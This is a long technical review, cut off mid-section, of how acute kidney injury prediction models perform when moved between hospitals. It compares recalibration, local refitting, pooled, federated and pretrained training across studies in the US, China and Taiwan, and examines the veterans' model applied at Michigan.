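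In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained gradient-boosted trees to estimate, once a day, a patient's risk of AKI over the next 48 hours. The training records came from the University of Kansas Medical Center, which supplied 153,821 admissions from 2010 to 2018. The team then applied the model to five other health systems in Texas, Nebraska, Missouri and Wisconsin, first unchanged and then refitted on each system's own data.

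The test should have favoured using the model unchanged, because all six systems had already converted their records to a common format for PCORnet, a national research network. The team let an automated procedure choose inputs from everything in that format. This produced 38,920 variables in Kansas, of which only 1,933 existed at all six systems.

On later Kansas patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.81 for AKI of stage 2 or worse and 0.76 for AKI of any stage. Without refitting, its AUROC for stage 2 or worse was between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other five systems. At one system, refitting raised the AUROC for any AKI from 0.71 to 0.83 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.08 to 0.15. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the positive predictive value (PPV) averaged over all alert thresholds. For predicting any AKI in the next 24 hours, the refitted models had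 AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 across the five systems, compared with 0.66 to 0.81 for the unchanged model.

The team looked for causes by comparing which inputs mattered at each system. In Kansas, the second most important input was exposure to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, recorded under one code in a standard drug dictionary. The other systems also gave vancomycin but recorded it under broader or narrower codes in the same dictionary, so the unchanged model had no vancomycin signal for any outside patient.

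Blood tests caused similar problems. Models at some systems relied on glucose measured in serum, and models at others relied on glucose from an automated test strip, which has a separate code. Lasko and colleagues add that hospitals using the same laboratory dictionary can still assign different codes to equivalent tests. They also mention results filed under the wrong units.

Other differences between systems were not due to coding. In Kansas, higher haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, was associated with a lower risk of stage 2 or worse, but at one outside system it was associated with a higher risk. (The paper's discussion reverses these two results, but the haemoglobin levels it reports fit the order given here.) Younger patients had a higher risk of stage 2 or worse at most systems, but at one system age made no clear difference. A model with a fixed rule for haemoglobin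 or age will therefore be wrong at some systems, even if staff translate the codes carefully.

Refitting dealt with all of these problems together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. At least one of them didn't require refitting, since a programmer could repair the vancomycin code in an afternoon. The refitted models could also use local codes that Kansas didn't have, which gave them an advantage over a model limited to the Kansas list.

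Churpek and colleagues' Chicago model, which also uses boosted trees, kept its AUROC for stage 2 or worse at two nearby health systems. The model relied mostly on vital signs and routine blood tests. The common format that Song's team used lacked heart rate and oxygen saturation, so their model had fewer physiological measurements and relied more on drug and procedure codes, which vary most between hospitals.

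### Estimating the loss before moving a model

Song and colleagues also wanted a hospital to be able to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose there without having to label its own AKI cases. They adapted a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of values are. It starts from a similarity score between two values x and y, commonly

κ(x, y) = e^(−(x − y)² / 2σ²),

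which is 1 when the values are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. For each input, such as creatinine, the calculation compares patients in pairs:

discrepancy = average κ within Kansas + average κ within the new hospital − 2 × average κ between the two.

If the two hospitals have the same distribution of creatinine, a patient from Kansas is on average as similar to a patient from the new hospital as to another patient from Kansas, and the terms cancel to about zero. If the distributions differ, the average similarity between hospitals falls and the discrepancy rises. For a yes-or-no input, the formula reduces to a constant times (p − q)², where p and q are the shares of patients with a "yes" at each hospital. If 30% of patients receive a drug at one hospital and 20% at the other, the squared gap is 0.01. If the second hospital has no record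 of anyone receiving it, the squared gap is 0.09, nine times as large.

The standard statistic can't handle an input that is completely missing at the new hospital, so the team adjusted it. They fill the gap with values from the extreme ends of the input's distribution in Kansas, which gives a missing input a large discrepancy. They then weight each input by how much it improves the Kansas model. The result is the adjusted maximum mean discrepancy. The team calculated it repeatedly, adding inputs in order of importance, and it jumped when they added the second one, the vancomycin code.

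Next, they compared the discrepancy at each outside system with the AUROC that the model had lost there. With only the most important input, the correlation was 0.15. It peaked at 0.95 with the top 13, and the line through the points was

drop in AUROC = −0.018 + 0.344x,

where x is the adjusted discrepancy. At x = 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.016, so a model with an AUROC of 0.81 in Kansas should score about 0.79. The article gives 0.77 because it multiplies 0.344 by 0.1 and leaves out the −0.018. The line reaches the largest observed loss, 0.13, at x = 0.43, and below about 0.05 it predicts a small gain.

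The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only five outside systems and the team chose 13 inputs because that number gave the best fit to those same systems. When the team repeated the exercise with each of the six systems as the training site and with three kinds of model, 16 of the 18 correlations were above 0.9. But a combined analysis gave a slope of 0.257, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At x = 0.43, that range implies a loss of 0.02 to 0.18, which would include both a model worth installing and one worth rejecting. All 18 models came from the same six systems, so nobody outside that group has tested the line.

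Another limitation is that the measure compares the inputs one at a time and never uses outcomes, so it can't detect a hospital where haemoglobin has the usual distribution but the opposite relation to kidney injury. Although a high score is a good reason to look for a missing code, a model may be unsafe to use unchanged even when the score is low.

### What each repair needs

If a model does lose accuracy, a hospital can choose among repairs that change progressively more of it. The two lightest are forms of recalibration, and both work on the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a predicted risk p:

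corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

Changing only the intercept, a, moves every patient's risk in the same direction. An intercept of −0.69 halves everyone's odds, so a 10% risk becomes 5% and a 50% risk becomes 33%. Changing the slope, b, spreads the risks out or pulls them together. A slope of 0.7 suits a model whose predictions are too extreme, because it raises a 2% risk to 6% and lowers a 90% risk to 82%.

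| Repair | Problem it can correct | Local data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | All risks too high or too low | The model's scores and the outcomes, with some tens of cases |
| New slope | Risks too extreme or too cautious | The same, with cases across low and high scores |
| Refit | Inputs that relate differently to AKI | The full inputs for every patient, with hundreds or thousands of cases |
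| New inputs | Important local information that the model ignores | The same as for a refit, plus clean records of the new inputs that are available while the patient is in hospital |

The standard error of an intercept is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 70 cases, a hospital can estimate its correction to the odds to within about 25%, which is rough but useful if the original risks are wrong by a factor of two. The margin for the slope is about ±0.2 when patients' risks vary widely, so the hospital could distinguish a slope of 0.6 from the ideal of 1, but not a slope of 0.9.

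Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. At the hospital system where refitting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.83, Song and colleagues found that the unchanged model's calibration was not significantly worse than the refitted model's. Recalibration would have corrected little there, even though the unchanged model ranked patients badly.

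Pike's study shows that recalibration can fall short when hospitals measure patients less often. Using data from the 205 American hospitals, Pike deleted some of the test patients' measurements at random to imitate such hospitals. With half of the measurements gone, the model that used measurement patterns lost its advantage over the model that used only trends. Recalibrating with a new intercept and slope restored more than half of the advantage, and retraining on similarly thinned records restored nearly all of it. With three quarters gone, recalibration left no clear advantage, while retraining restored it in full. However, the retrained models did worse than the originals on complete records, so a hospital that refits to sparse charting and later charts more thoroughly would have to refit again.

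Some methods of adapting a model need no outcome data from the new hospital. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe how developers can give more weight to the training patients who most resemble those at the new hospital. Each patient's weight is the ratio of how common their characteristics are at the new hospital to how common they are in the training data. This requires the original training records, which a hospital buying a model usually doesn't have. The weights also can't help when patients with the same characteristics have a different risk at the new hospital.

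### A 20-input model in China

Song's model drew its inputs from tens of thousands of variables, so it was unusually exposed to differences in coding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from a much shorter list in *Development and validation of a real-time prediction model for acute kidney injury*. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 47,750 patients at Peking University First Hospital. The model uses 20 inputs and updates its prediction every six hours.

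Zhang and colleagues list five independent validation hospitals in their abstract, but according to their supplement, one of the five groups is the home hospital's own patients from 2020, so four hospitals were new to the model. Without changes, the model's AUROC for any AKI within 48 hours ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, with the highest value at the home hospital. After refitting, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The figures for stage 2 or worse at each hospital, published in the replies to reviewers, show the same improvement.

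| Patients | Unchanged model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University First Hospital, 2020 | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Sichuan Provincial People's Hospital | 0.854 | 0.921 |
| Second Affiliated Hospital, Harbin | 0.830 | 0.875 |
| Miyun District Hospital, Beijing | 0.888 | 0.932 |
| Taiyuan Hospital | 0.862 | 0.913 |

These gains are weaker evidence for local refitting than they seem, because the team didn't train a separate model for each hospital. They added 2,500 samples from each group to the original training data and trained one model on the mixture, after finding that larger samples barely helped. This is close to what supporters of multi-hospital training recommend. Performance also improved by 0.044 for the home hospital's 2020 patients, about as much as for patients in Harbin and Miyun, so something other than the move to a new hospital, perhaps changes over time, must explain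 part of the improvement.

The study more clearly supports the claim that the same input can mean different things in different places. One of the 20 inputs is cardiac troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. It was missing for 17% of the home hospital's 2020 patients, 59% in Taiyuan, 79% in Harbin, 98% in Sichuan and 99.9% in Miyun. The team filled the gaps with normal values, assuming that doctors who hadn't ordered the test saw little risk. As a result, the input was nearly constant in Miyun.

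One reviewer worried about three other inputs that depend on medical practice: diuretics (drugs that increase urine), infusions of the blood protein albumin, and admission to intensive care. All three were among the model's most influential inputs. When the team retrained the model without them, the AUROC for any AKI fell from 0.885 to 0.848 in Miyun but only from 0.898 to 0.895 in Taiyuan. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers should check whether such inputs behave consistently before using them in another country. Another reviewer suggested that hospitals share a core of about ten inputs and each add their own, such as heart markers at a cardiac hospital. The team adopted this as a plan for future use.

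Refitting did not make the alerts precise. At the threshold the team chose for each hospital, 24% of flagged patients at the home hospital developed AKI within 48 hours of the alert, compared with 10% in Miyun, where fewer than 4% of all patients developed it at any point in their stay.

### Checking again after installation

Even at its own hospital, the AUROC of Zhang's model for any AKI fell from 0.91 on held-out patients from the original data to 0.85 on the 2020 patients. Because performance can change over time at one hospital, Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in both space and time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so one good external result can't settle whether a model works.

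Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose a procedure for testing and refitting a model at each hospital. Before using the model, the hospital tests it on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the predictions without showing them to staff, and compares them with what happens to the patients. It fine-tunes the model on the data from this period, even if there isn't much, and repeats the test at intervals after the model goes live.

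They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, and that success on one or two of them is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. They expect the worst results from models that use operational inputs, meaning records of how a hospital delivers care. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also note that after critics showed how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed locally, the company said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, have since also argued for evaluating such tools locally.

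Youssef and colleagues' article is a two-page letter without a trial of the procedure, and it supports local testing more directly than local refitting. A hospital could test a model every year and leave it unchanged if it still performed well. It's also hard to see why recurring local tests should replace external ones, since an external test can identify a poor model before a hospital spends months on a silent trial.

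Refitting is also harder once a model is in use, because its alerts can change the outcomes in the records. If doctors respond to an alert and prevent a kidney injury, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. Ploddi and colleagues note that a successful model can therefore appear to get worse over time. Refitting on those records would train the model to treat the warning signs as harmless. Lasko and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a 1997 model of pneumonia deaths. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because staff were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model was right about patients who received that care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous.

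### Hospitals with too few cases

The main objection to refitting at every hospital is that many have too little data to do it. Suppose a hospital has about 70 cases of stage 2 or worse a year, as in the earlier example. If it split its data as Song and colleagues did, with 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing, the test set would contain about ten cases. With ten cases, a model whose true AUROC is 0.80 could easily score anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. The hospital couldn't tell whether refitting had made the model better or worse, and it would have replaced a model tested by others with one that no one else had tested.

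Published refits come from much larger samples. The smallest outside system in Song's study had 19,542 admissions and 2,963 cases of any AKI, although only 620 reached stage 2. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict dialysis but left it out of their paper, partly because the two local hospitals had too few dialysis patients. Collecting more years of data helps only up to a point, because the hospital tested and coded differently in earlier years.

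Song and colleagues suggest that a hospital without enough good data should use their discrepancy score to decide whether to run an outside model unchanged. Because the fitted line is so uncertain, it would be safer to use the score to check for missing inputs, then estimate a new intercept if the hospital has enough cases.

A hospital can also keep most of the original model and let local data change only part of it. Researchers at Michigan added ten trees to a rebuilt version of the veterans' model. Piatek reports in *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that the model needed adjustment before it worked there. Zhang's team instead mixed a small local sample into a large existing dataset, but that requires hospitals to put their records in one place. Data protection rules in Harbin didn't allow this, so the team could only continue training the existing model on Harbin's own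 patients. The first attempt gave the weakest results of the five groups. After the team added another small share of Harbin data, the proportion of flagged patients who developed AKI within 48 hours rose from 18% to 31% at the same threshold, and the proportion of cases the model caught rose from 72% to 76%. Federated training, in which hospitals exchange model updates but not patient records, is meant to provide the benefit of pooling under rules like Harbin's.

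## The case for training on many hospitals

Many hospitals have too few cases to refit a model, and a model from elsewhere may depend on codes and habits that those hospitals don't share. A third group of researchers proposes to solve both problems by training on many hospitals from the start. If one hospital in the training data records vancomycin under a broad drug code and another under a narrow one, the model can learn to use both. If the timing of a creatinine test predicts injury at only one of the hospitals, training tends to give it less weight. Training on more hospitals also makes it more likely that a new hospital resembles one already in the data.

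Small hospitals should gain the most, because they can add their few cases to a network's data and use a model trained on thousands of cases. Researchers can pool the hospitals' records in one place, exchange models while the records stay at each hospital, or pretrain a shared model that each hospital then adapts.

### Pooling records from Florida and Pittsburgh

To pool records, hospitals first sign an agreement on privacy and permitted use. Each hospital then removes names and other identifiers and converts its codes and units to match a shared list of inputs. The developers combine the records, train a single model and send it to every hospital.

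In *Acute kidney injury prediction for non-critical care patients*, Adiyeke, Ren and colleagues (2024) used the records of ordinary-ward patients, 127,202 from the University of Florida's health system and 46,815 from the University of Pittsburgh's. They trained a separate recurrent network on each system's patients and a third on both groups. Every 12 hours, the networks estimate a patient's risk of AKI of stage 2 or worse in the next 48 hours. The team tested all three on held-out patients from each system.

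The two groups of patients were very different. Patients in Florida had an average age of 55 and a median baseline eGFR of 97, compared with 71 and 78 in Pittsburgh. AKI of any stage developed in 14% of the Florida admissions used for training and 36% of those from Pittsburgh.

| Training data | AUROC in Florida | AUROC in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Florida only | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pittsburgh only | 0.77 | 0.83 |
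| Both | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The network trained on both groups scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the one borrowed from the other system, but no higher than the local one. At the threshold the team chose, about 2% of its alerts in Florida and 6% in Pittsburgh were correct, much the same as with the local networks. Pooling was convenient because it gave the two systems one model that worked equally well in both. The study had no third hospital, so it can't show whether the two-site network would have done better than the others somewhere new.

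More varied training data seemed to help African American patients. In Florida, the Pittsburgh network's AUROC was 0.72 for African American patients and 0.78 for everyone else. African American patients made up 11% of the Pittsburgh training admissions and 22% of Florida's. The two-site network scored 0.80 and 0.82, although Florida's own network had already reached 0.79 for African American patients.

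Multi-hospital results can also look better than they are. When Adiyeke and colleagues tested the two-site network on both groups together, its AUROC was 0.85, higher than in either group alone. Mixing the groups probably explains part of this. Patients without AKI in Pittsburgh were about three times as likely as those in Florida to progress to stage 2 or worse, so scoring Pittsburgh patients higher raised the combined AUROC, but that doesn't help a doctor rank the patients on one ward.

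Pooling also loses inputs, since the team had to drop variables that either system lacked. The loss may be greater for free text, which varies with local templates and abbreviations. *Development and external validation of multimodal postoperative acute kidney injury risk* (2023) describes models that are multimodal, combining ordinary record data with clinical notes. They were trained at Loyola and tested at the University of Wisconsin. Koyner, Martin and colleagues have since developed a multimodal network across several centres to predict moderate to severe AKI, described in *Multicenter Development and Validation of a Multimodal Deep Learning Model* (2025). Churpek, who led the test of the Chicago model, is a co-author of the 2025 paper.

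### Federated learning in Taiwan

In federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the same starting network. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own patients and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them. In the most common version, the average is

new weights = Σ (n_k ÷ N) × (weights from hospital k),

where n_k is the number of patients at hospital k and N is the total. The server sends the average back and the cycle repeats. In a network of three hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients, the largest supplies 80% of the average and the smallest 5%.

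Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, tried training across five Taiwanese hospitals. They first trained a neural network at Taichung Veterans General Hospital alone, using 21 inputs to predict AKI in intensive care 24 hours ahead. Its AUROC was 0.911 on later patients there, 0.865, 0.825 and 0.812 at three other hospitals, and 0.760 at the fourth, Taipei Veterans General Hospital.

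The AKI rate at those four hospitals ranged from 24.9% to 67.2%. The network did worst at Taipei Veterans, where the rate was highest, and missed 45% of the AKI cases there. Taipei Veterans also supplied only 2,874 admissions, while each of the others supplied more than 10,000.

The team then trained a federated network on records from 2018 and 2019 at all five hospitals. Training took 30 rounds, and in each round every hospital made two passes over its own data. On patients from 2020, the federated network's AUROC was 0.012 to 0.039 higher than the Taichung network's at the four other hospitals. In Taichung the gain was 0.003, which was not statistically significant.

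This comparison favours the federated network, because it had trained on earlier patients from all of the hospitals, while the Taichung network had trained on patients from only one. The gain may therefore come from local data and not from the number of hospitals. Including a network refitted separately at each hospital would have helped to settle this. The gain was also small compared with the original loss. Even if Taipei Veterans had the largest improvement, its AUROC would still have been about 0.11 below Taichung's.

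The AUROCs are probably higher than they would be on a working ward. For patients with AKI, Huang and colleagues took inputs from a six-hour window starting 24 hours before the injury, which staff can't identify in advance. They also cite a smaller experiment by Dang and colleagues, who used 6,641 patients from 28 hospitals in the eICU database. Federated training raised the AUROC in that experiment from 0.709 for local models to 0.724.

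### Thirty-one heart-surgery hospitals

Cao compared local, federated and pooled training on the same patients, using 66,166 heart operations at 31 American hospitals. The models predict AKI between the second and seventh days after surgery. Cao trained them on operations before March 2020 at 23 hospitals, tested them on later operations, and set aside four other hospitals for external validation.

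Cao's federated method, called stacking, uses boosted trees, which have no single set of weights to average. It works as follows:

1. Each hospital divides its patients into a training group and a weighting group. It trains its own model on the training group and sends the model to the central server.
2. The server sends the whole collection of models to every hospital.
3. Each hospital runs all the models on its weighting group and returns the predicted risks.
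4. The server uses those risks to train a final model, which learns how much to rely on each hospital's model, and sends it to everyone.

For a new patient, the hospital runs every model in the collection, and the final model combines their results into one risk estimate. The procedure takes one pass, while the Taiwanese network took 30 rounds. The table gives the AUROC of each approach.

| Outcome | Local models, later patients | Federated, later patients | Pooled, later patients | Federated, four new hospitals | Pooled, four new hospitals |
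|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.882 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.796 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Stage 3 | 0.821 | 0.887 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

Federated training kept most of the benefit of pooling the data, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.03 lower than pooled training. The models scored higher at the new hospitals, but patients there were healthier on several measures, and 18.6% of them developed AKI, compared with 28.8% of the later patients at the training hospitals. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models improved when they were transferred. The most influential input was the first creatinine result after surgery, which is an early value of the measurement that defines the outcome.

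For any AKI, the pooled model beat the local model at all 18 hospitals with enough cases to train a local model. At a hospital with 36 training operations, the local model had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than guessing, and the pooled model had 0.835. At one with 2,473 operations, pooling raised the AUROC from 0.777 to 0.835. At the largest hospital, with 16,251 operations, pooling raised it only from 0.886 to 0.898, and the federated model did slightly worse than the local one.

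Cao also trained on networks of different sizes, drawing the member hospitals at random 100 times for each size. On the four new hospitals, the pooled model's average AUROC for any AKI rose from 0.742 with one training hospital to 0.797 with two, 0.839 with four, 0.868 with ten and 0.882 with all 23. Going from one hospital to four accounted for more than two thirds of the gain, and the last thirteen hospitals added only 0.014. The federated model scored lower, at 0.693 with one hospital, 0.783 with four and 0.865 with 23.

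The largest hospital supplied 37% of the training operations but gained very little. Cao argues for encouraging such hospitals to take part and rewarding them for it, because small hospitals depend on their data. Cao also thinks the results count against a record-software vendor's decision to build a separate sepsis model for each hospital. That may go too far because, as Cao acknowledges, a common condition such as sepsis gives a hospital many more cases to learn from than heart surgery does.

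### Pretraining a shared model

Pooling and federation need labelled outcomes from the participating hospitals, while pretraining gets much of its information from unlabelled records. Developers arrange each patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results in time order, like words in a text. They hide some of these events and train a transformer to predict them from the rest, which teaches it which events tend to occur together. A hospital then adds a small output layer and continues training the model on its own labelled cases, which is called fine-tuning. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026), one such model was pretrained on the records of 28 million patients.

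Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer*, pretrained a model specifically for AKI. In a second training task, they swapped some kidney-related results, for example replacing a value in the highest band with one in the lowest, and trained the network to spot the swaps. They pretrained the model on 198,885 admissions to the University of Kansas Medical Center, the source of Song's model, and fine-tuned it on 33,115 more.

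On Kansas patients from 2021, the network predicted AKI at least 24 hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.855. The team then applied it unchanged to patients from the same year at health systems in Iowa, Texas and Pittsburgh, where its AUROC was between 0.775 and 0.799. A transformer of the same design without pretraining scored 0.028 to 0.040 lower at those three systems. Pretraining improved performance everywhere, but the network's AUROC was still 0.056 to 0.080 lower outside Kansas, even though AKI rates at the four systems were similar.

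The result most relevant to small hospitals is that the network reached 0.790 on Kansas patients with only 2% of the fine-tuning data, roughly 700 admissions and perhaps 90 cases of AKI. Boosted trees and the transformer without pretraining needed about 25% of the data to do as well. But the network had learned from Kansas records before the team reduced the labels, and the team didn't fine-tune it at an outside hospital, so this doesn't show that a hospital elsewhere could adapt it with 90 cases.

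Xu and colleagues also found that using the network's predicted risks to guide decisions helped only after recalibration, and they want each hospital to recalibrate the network before using it. Their study is weak evidence for training on many hospitals because all the pretraining records came from one health system. It mainly shows that unlabelled records are useful.

Zheng is more doubtful about pretraining on raw records, because a shared model can absorb local testing and billing habits and pass them to every hospital that adapts it. Zheng also argues that the advantage of pretraining shrinks when labels are scarce. Xu's team found the opposite in Kansas, where their network's lead was largest with the fewest labels. Zheng's paper proposes a framework and doesn't test a transfer between hospitals, so the concern about local habits is plausible but unmeasured.

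### More patients or more variety

Adding a hospital to a network adds both patients and variety, and most of Cao's gain seems to come from the added patients. The gain was very large for hospitals with a few dozen operations and close to zero for one with 16,251. Florida and Pittsburgh fit this pattern. Both had plenty of patients and gained almost nothing over their own models. None of these studies varied the number of hospitals while keeping the number of patients fixed, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

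Variety matters more when the hospital receiving the model has contributed no data. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, assembled 334,812 intensive-care stays from four sources: eICU, MIMIC-IV, a hospital in Amsterdam and one in Switzerland. They trained networks to predict every hour whether AKI would begin in the next six hours. They compared networks trained on one source with networks trained on three and tested on the fourth.

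Networks trained on a single source lost as much as 0.21 in AUROC when moved to another, with the largest loss when Amsterdam's network was tested on eICU patients. Networks trained on three sources mostly did about as well as the best single-source network, and sometimes worse for AKI. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that adding hospitals helps mainly by raising the chance that one of them is similar to the new hospital. That would explain why other researchers, who split the 208 eICU hospitals by region, struggled to find a region where models trained on the other regions failed.

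The gain did not reach every site. For Swiss patients, the network trained on the other three sources had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.826 for a network trained on Swiss data. The Swiss patients weren't unusual in age, sex or AKI rate. Their median age was 65, as at the other three sources, 36% were women, and 23% developed AKI, between Amsterdam's 19% and the 38 to 42% in the American data. A difference in how urine flow was recorded may partly explain the lower AUROC. The Swiss database stores the rate directly, but for the other three the team had to calculate it from the volume collected and the time between measurements. This affects both the network's inputs and its AKI labels.

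Ordinary training minimises the total error over all patients, so a network can do badly on a small or unusual hospital with little effect on the total. The team tried five training methods designed to prevent this. VREx, for example, penalises differences in error between the training hospitals, and GroupDRO gives extra weight to the training hospital with the largest error. The table gives the AUROC for AKI at each source when the team trained on the other three.

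| Source left out of training | Ordinary training | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| Switzerland | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx recovered about half of the performance lost in Switzerland but did worse than ordinary training everywhere else, by as much as 0.148. GroupDRO made little difference. None of the five methods was consistently better than ordinary training, and a developer can't know in advance whether the next hospital will be one where VREx helps.

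Networks trained on several sources also tended to overestimate risk at the source left out of training. A lower AKI rate helps explain this in Amsterdam, where 19% of eligible stays included AKI, compared with 37% at the other three sources combined. A network trained on those three will predict AKI at close to the higher rate. The receiving hospital would have to recalibrate it, no matter how many hospitals supplied the training data.

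When the team trained networks on all four sources, including the test source, the networks generally did at least as well as those trained on the test source alone. Results were similar at Cao's hospitals and the two in Florida and Pittsburgh. A hospital whose records differ from the rest therefore has more to gain from contributing data to a shared model than from installing one that others have trained.

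## The veterans' model at the University of Michigan

Most evidence on transfer compares different models at different hospitals, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the hospital caused a drop in performance. In *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran one model on veterans and then at the University of Michigan, first unchanged and then updated with Michigan data. Cao's thesis reprints the study with its full tables, and a later chapter adds a model trained only on Michigan patients. Readers can therefore compare the unchanged model, the lightly updated model and the locally trained model on the same test patients.

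### A rebuilt model

The Michigan team worked on the VA's computing platform, which had no graphics processors, the chips that make it practical to train large networks. Instead of rebuilding DeepMind's neural network, they copied the gradient-boosted trees that DeepMind had also fitted to the veterans' records. They chose the trees because these still beat the earlier published models, with an AUROC of 0.889 for AKI of any stage within 48 hours, against 0.921 for the network.

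The copy was less exact than the team wanted. It had 1,467 inputs, compared with 3,599 in DeepMind's trees, and it left out diagnosis codes and the headings of clinical notes because the platform couldn't handle them. Leaving out diagnosis codes may matter because the code for kidney cancer was one of DeepMind's most informative inputs. Cao suggests that this code may have signalled an upcoming operation to remove the kidney. The team also used only one year of admissions, from October 2016 to September 2017, and only each veteran's first stay.

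On veterans who were not in its training data, the rebuilt model had an AUROC of 0.820 for any AKI, 0.07 lower than DeepMind's tree-based model. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* presented the results as a finding about Google's system, but the researchers never ran DeepMind's own model. A stronger model might have transferred better or worse.

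The rebuilt model runs every six hours for up to seven days after admission. Each time, it summarises the previous 48 hours of vital signs and blood tests and the past week's use of 11 classes of drug, and combines these with the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and baseline creatinine. It then gives the probabilities of no AKI, stage 1, stage 2, stage 3 and dialysis over the next 48 hours. The risk of stage 2 or worse is the sum of the last three.

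The training data included patients who already had AKI, and their current stage was one of the inputs. For testing, the team counted only the six-hour intervals in which a patient had not yet reached the stage being predicted. The test for stage 2 or worse therefore included both patients without AKI and patients already in stage 1.

### Veterans and Michigan patients

The VA data covered 278,813 patients at 118 hospitals. The Michigan data covered all 165,359 stays by 97,506 patients between 2016 and 2020.

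| Characteristic | VA | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 94% | 50% |
| Mean age | 69 | 57 |
| Black | 20% | 11% |
| Baseline eGFR of 60 or more | 73% | 81% |
| Diabetes | 36% | 29% |
| Heart failure | 14% | 26% |
| Liver disease | 9% | 20% |
| Mean length of stay | 5.3 days | 6.6 days |

Michigan's patients were on average twelve years younger than the veterans and had better kidney function, yet their rate of heart failure was nearly twice as high. Part of that gap arose because the model's input for heart failure was defined differently in the two systems. The team used diagnoses from the year before admission for veterans and diagnoses from the current stay for Michigan patients. A patient whose heart failure was first recorded during the stay would therefore count in Michigan but not at the VA.

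Using diagnoses from the current stay could also inflate the Michigan results. Hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes at discharge. If these codes came from that final list, a prediction made on the first day would use diagnoses that nobody had yet recorded.

### Unchanged use in Michigan

The team tested the model on 55,746 veterans and 99,248 Michigan stays. The table shows the AUROC for each outcome and the share of eligible six-hour intervals followed by that outcome within 48 hours.

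| Outcome | AUROC, VA | AUROC, Michigan | Intervals followed by it, VA | Intervals followed by it, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.820 | 0.847 | 3.53% | 3.76% |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.41% | 0.86% |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.22% | 0.39% |
| Dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.11% | 0.08% |

The model performed better in Michigan than at the VA on the outcome in the first row, but its AUROC for stage 2 or worse was 0.12 lower. A hospital that checked only the first row would have missed this drop. It matters because Michigan patients were twice as likely as veterans to reach that stage in any given interval.

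The Chicago model showed the opposite pattern, which Churpek and colleagues attributed to its physiological inputs. The veterans' model also relied on vital signs and routine blood tests, with no billing codes for drugs or procedures, yet its performance fell most where that explanation predicts the smallest drop. Physiological inputs may help a model transfer, but they evidently don't guarantee it.

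Cao doesn't offer a specific cause for the fall. One clue is that AKI was more often severe in Michigan, where about 24 of every 100 stays in which a patient newly developed AKI also newly reached stage 2 or worse, compared with 16 at the VA. A model trained on veterans would have learned from many patients who stayed in stage 1, and the signs that separate them from patients who get worse may be different at a referral hospital that treats more liver disease and heart failure. This is a guess that the study didn't test.

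Results also varied within the VA. The AUROC for any AKI ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across individual VA hospitals, a far wider spread than the gap between the VA and Michigan, even though all of these hospitals had contributed training data. Cao takes the spread as a sign that even a strong model may not work at every site in its own system, but chance must account for some of it. An average VA hospital had about 470 patients in the test set, of whom perhaps 45 developed AKI. The smallest hospitals on the chart had only 30 or so patients in all, and with three or four AKI cases, almost any AUROC is possible.

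Race made much less difference. The AUROC for any AKI was 0.811 for Black veterans and 0.822 for white veterans, and 0.843 for Black patients and 0.846 for white patients in Michigan. Cao suggests that the high proportion of Black patients in the VA data may explain the small gap.

### Risks that were too high

The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into ten groups from lowest to highest risk, compared the average predicted risk in each group with the observed rate, and averaged the gaps:

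error = Σ (n_m ÷ N) × |observed rate in group m − predicted risk in group m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total.

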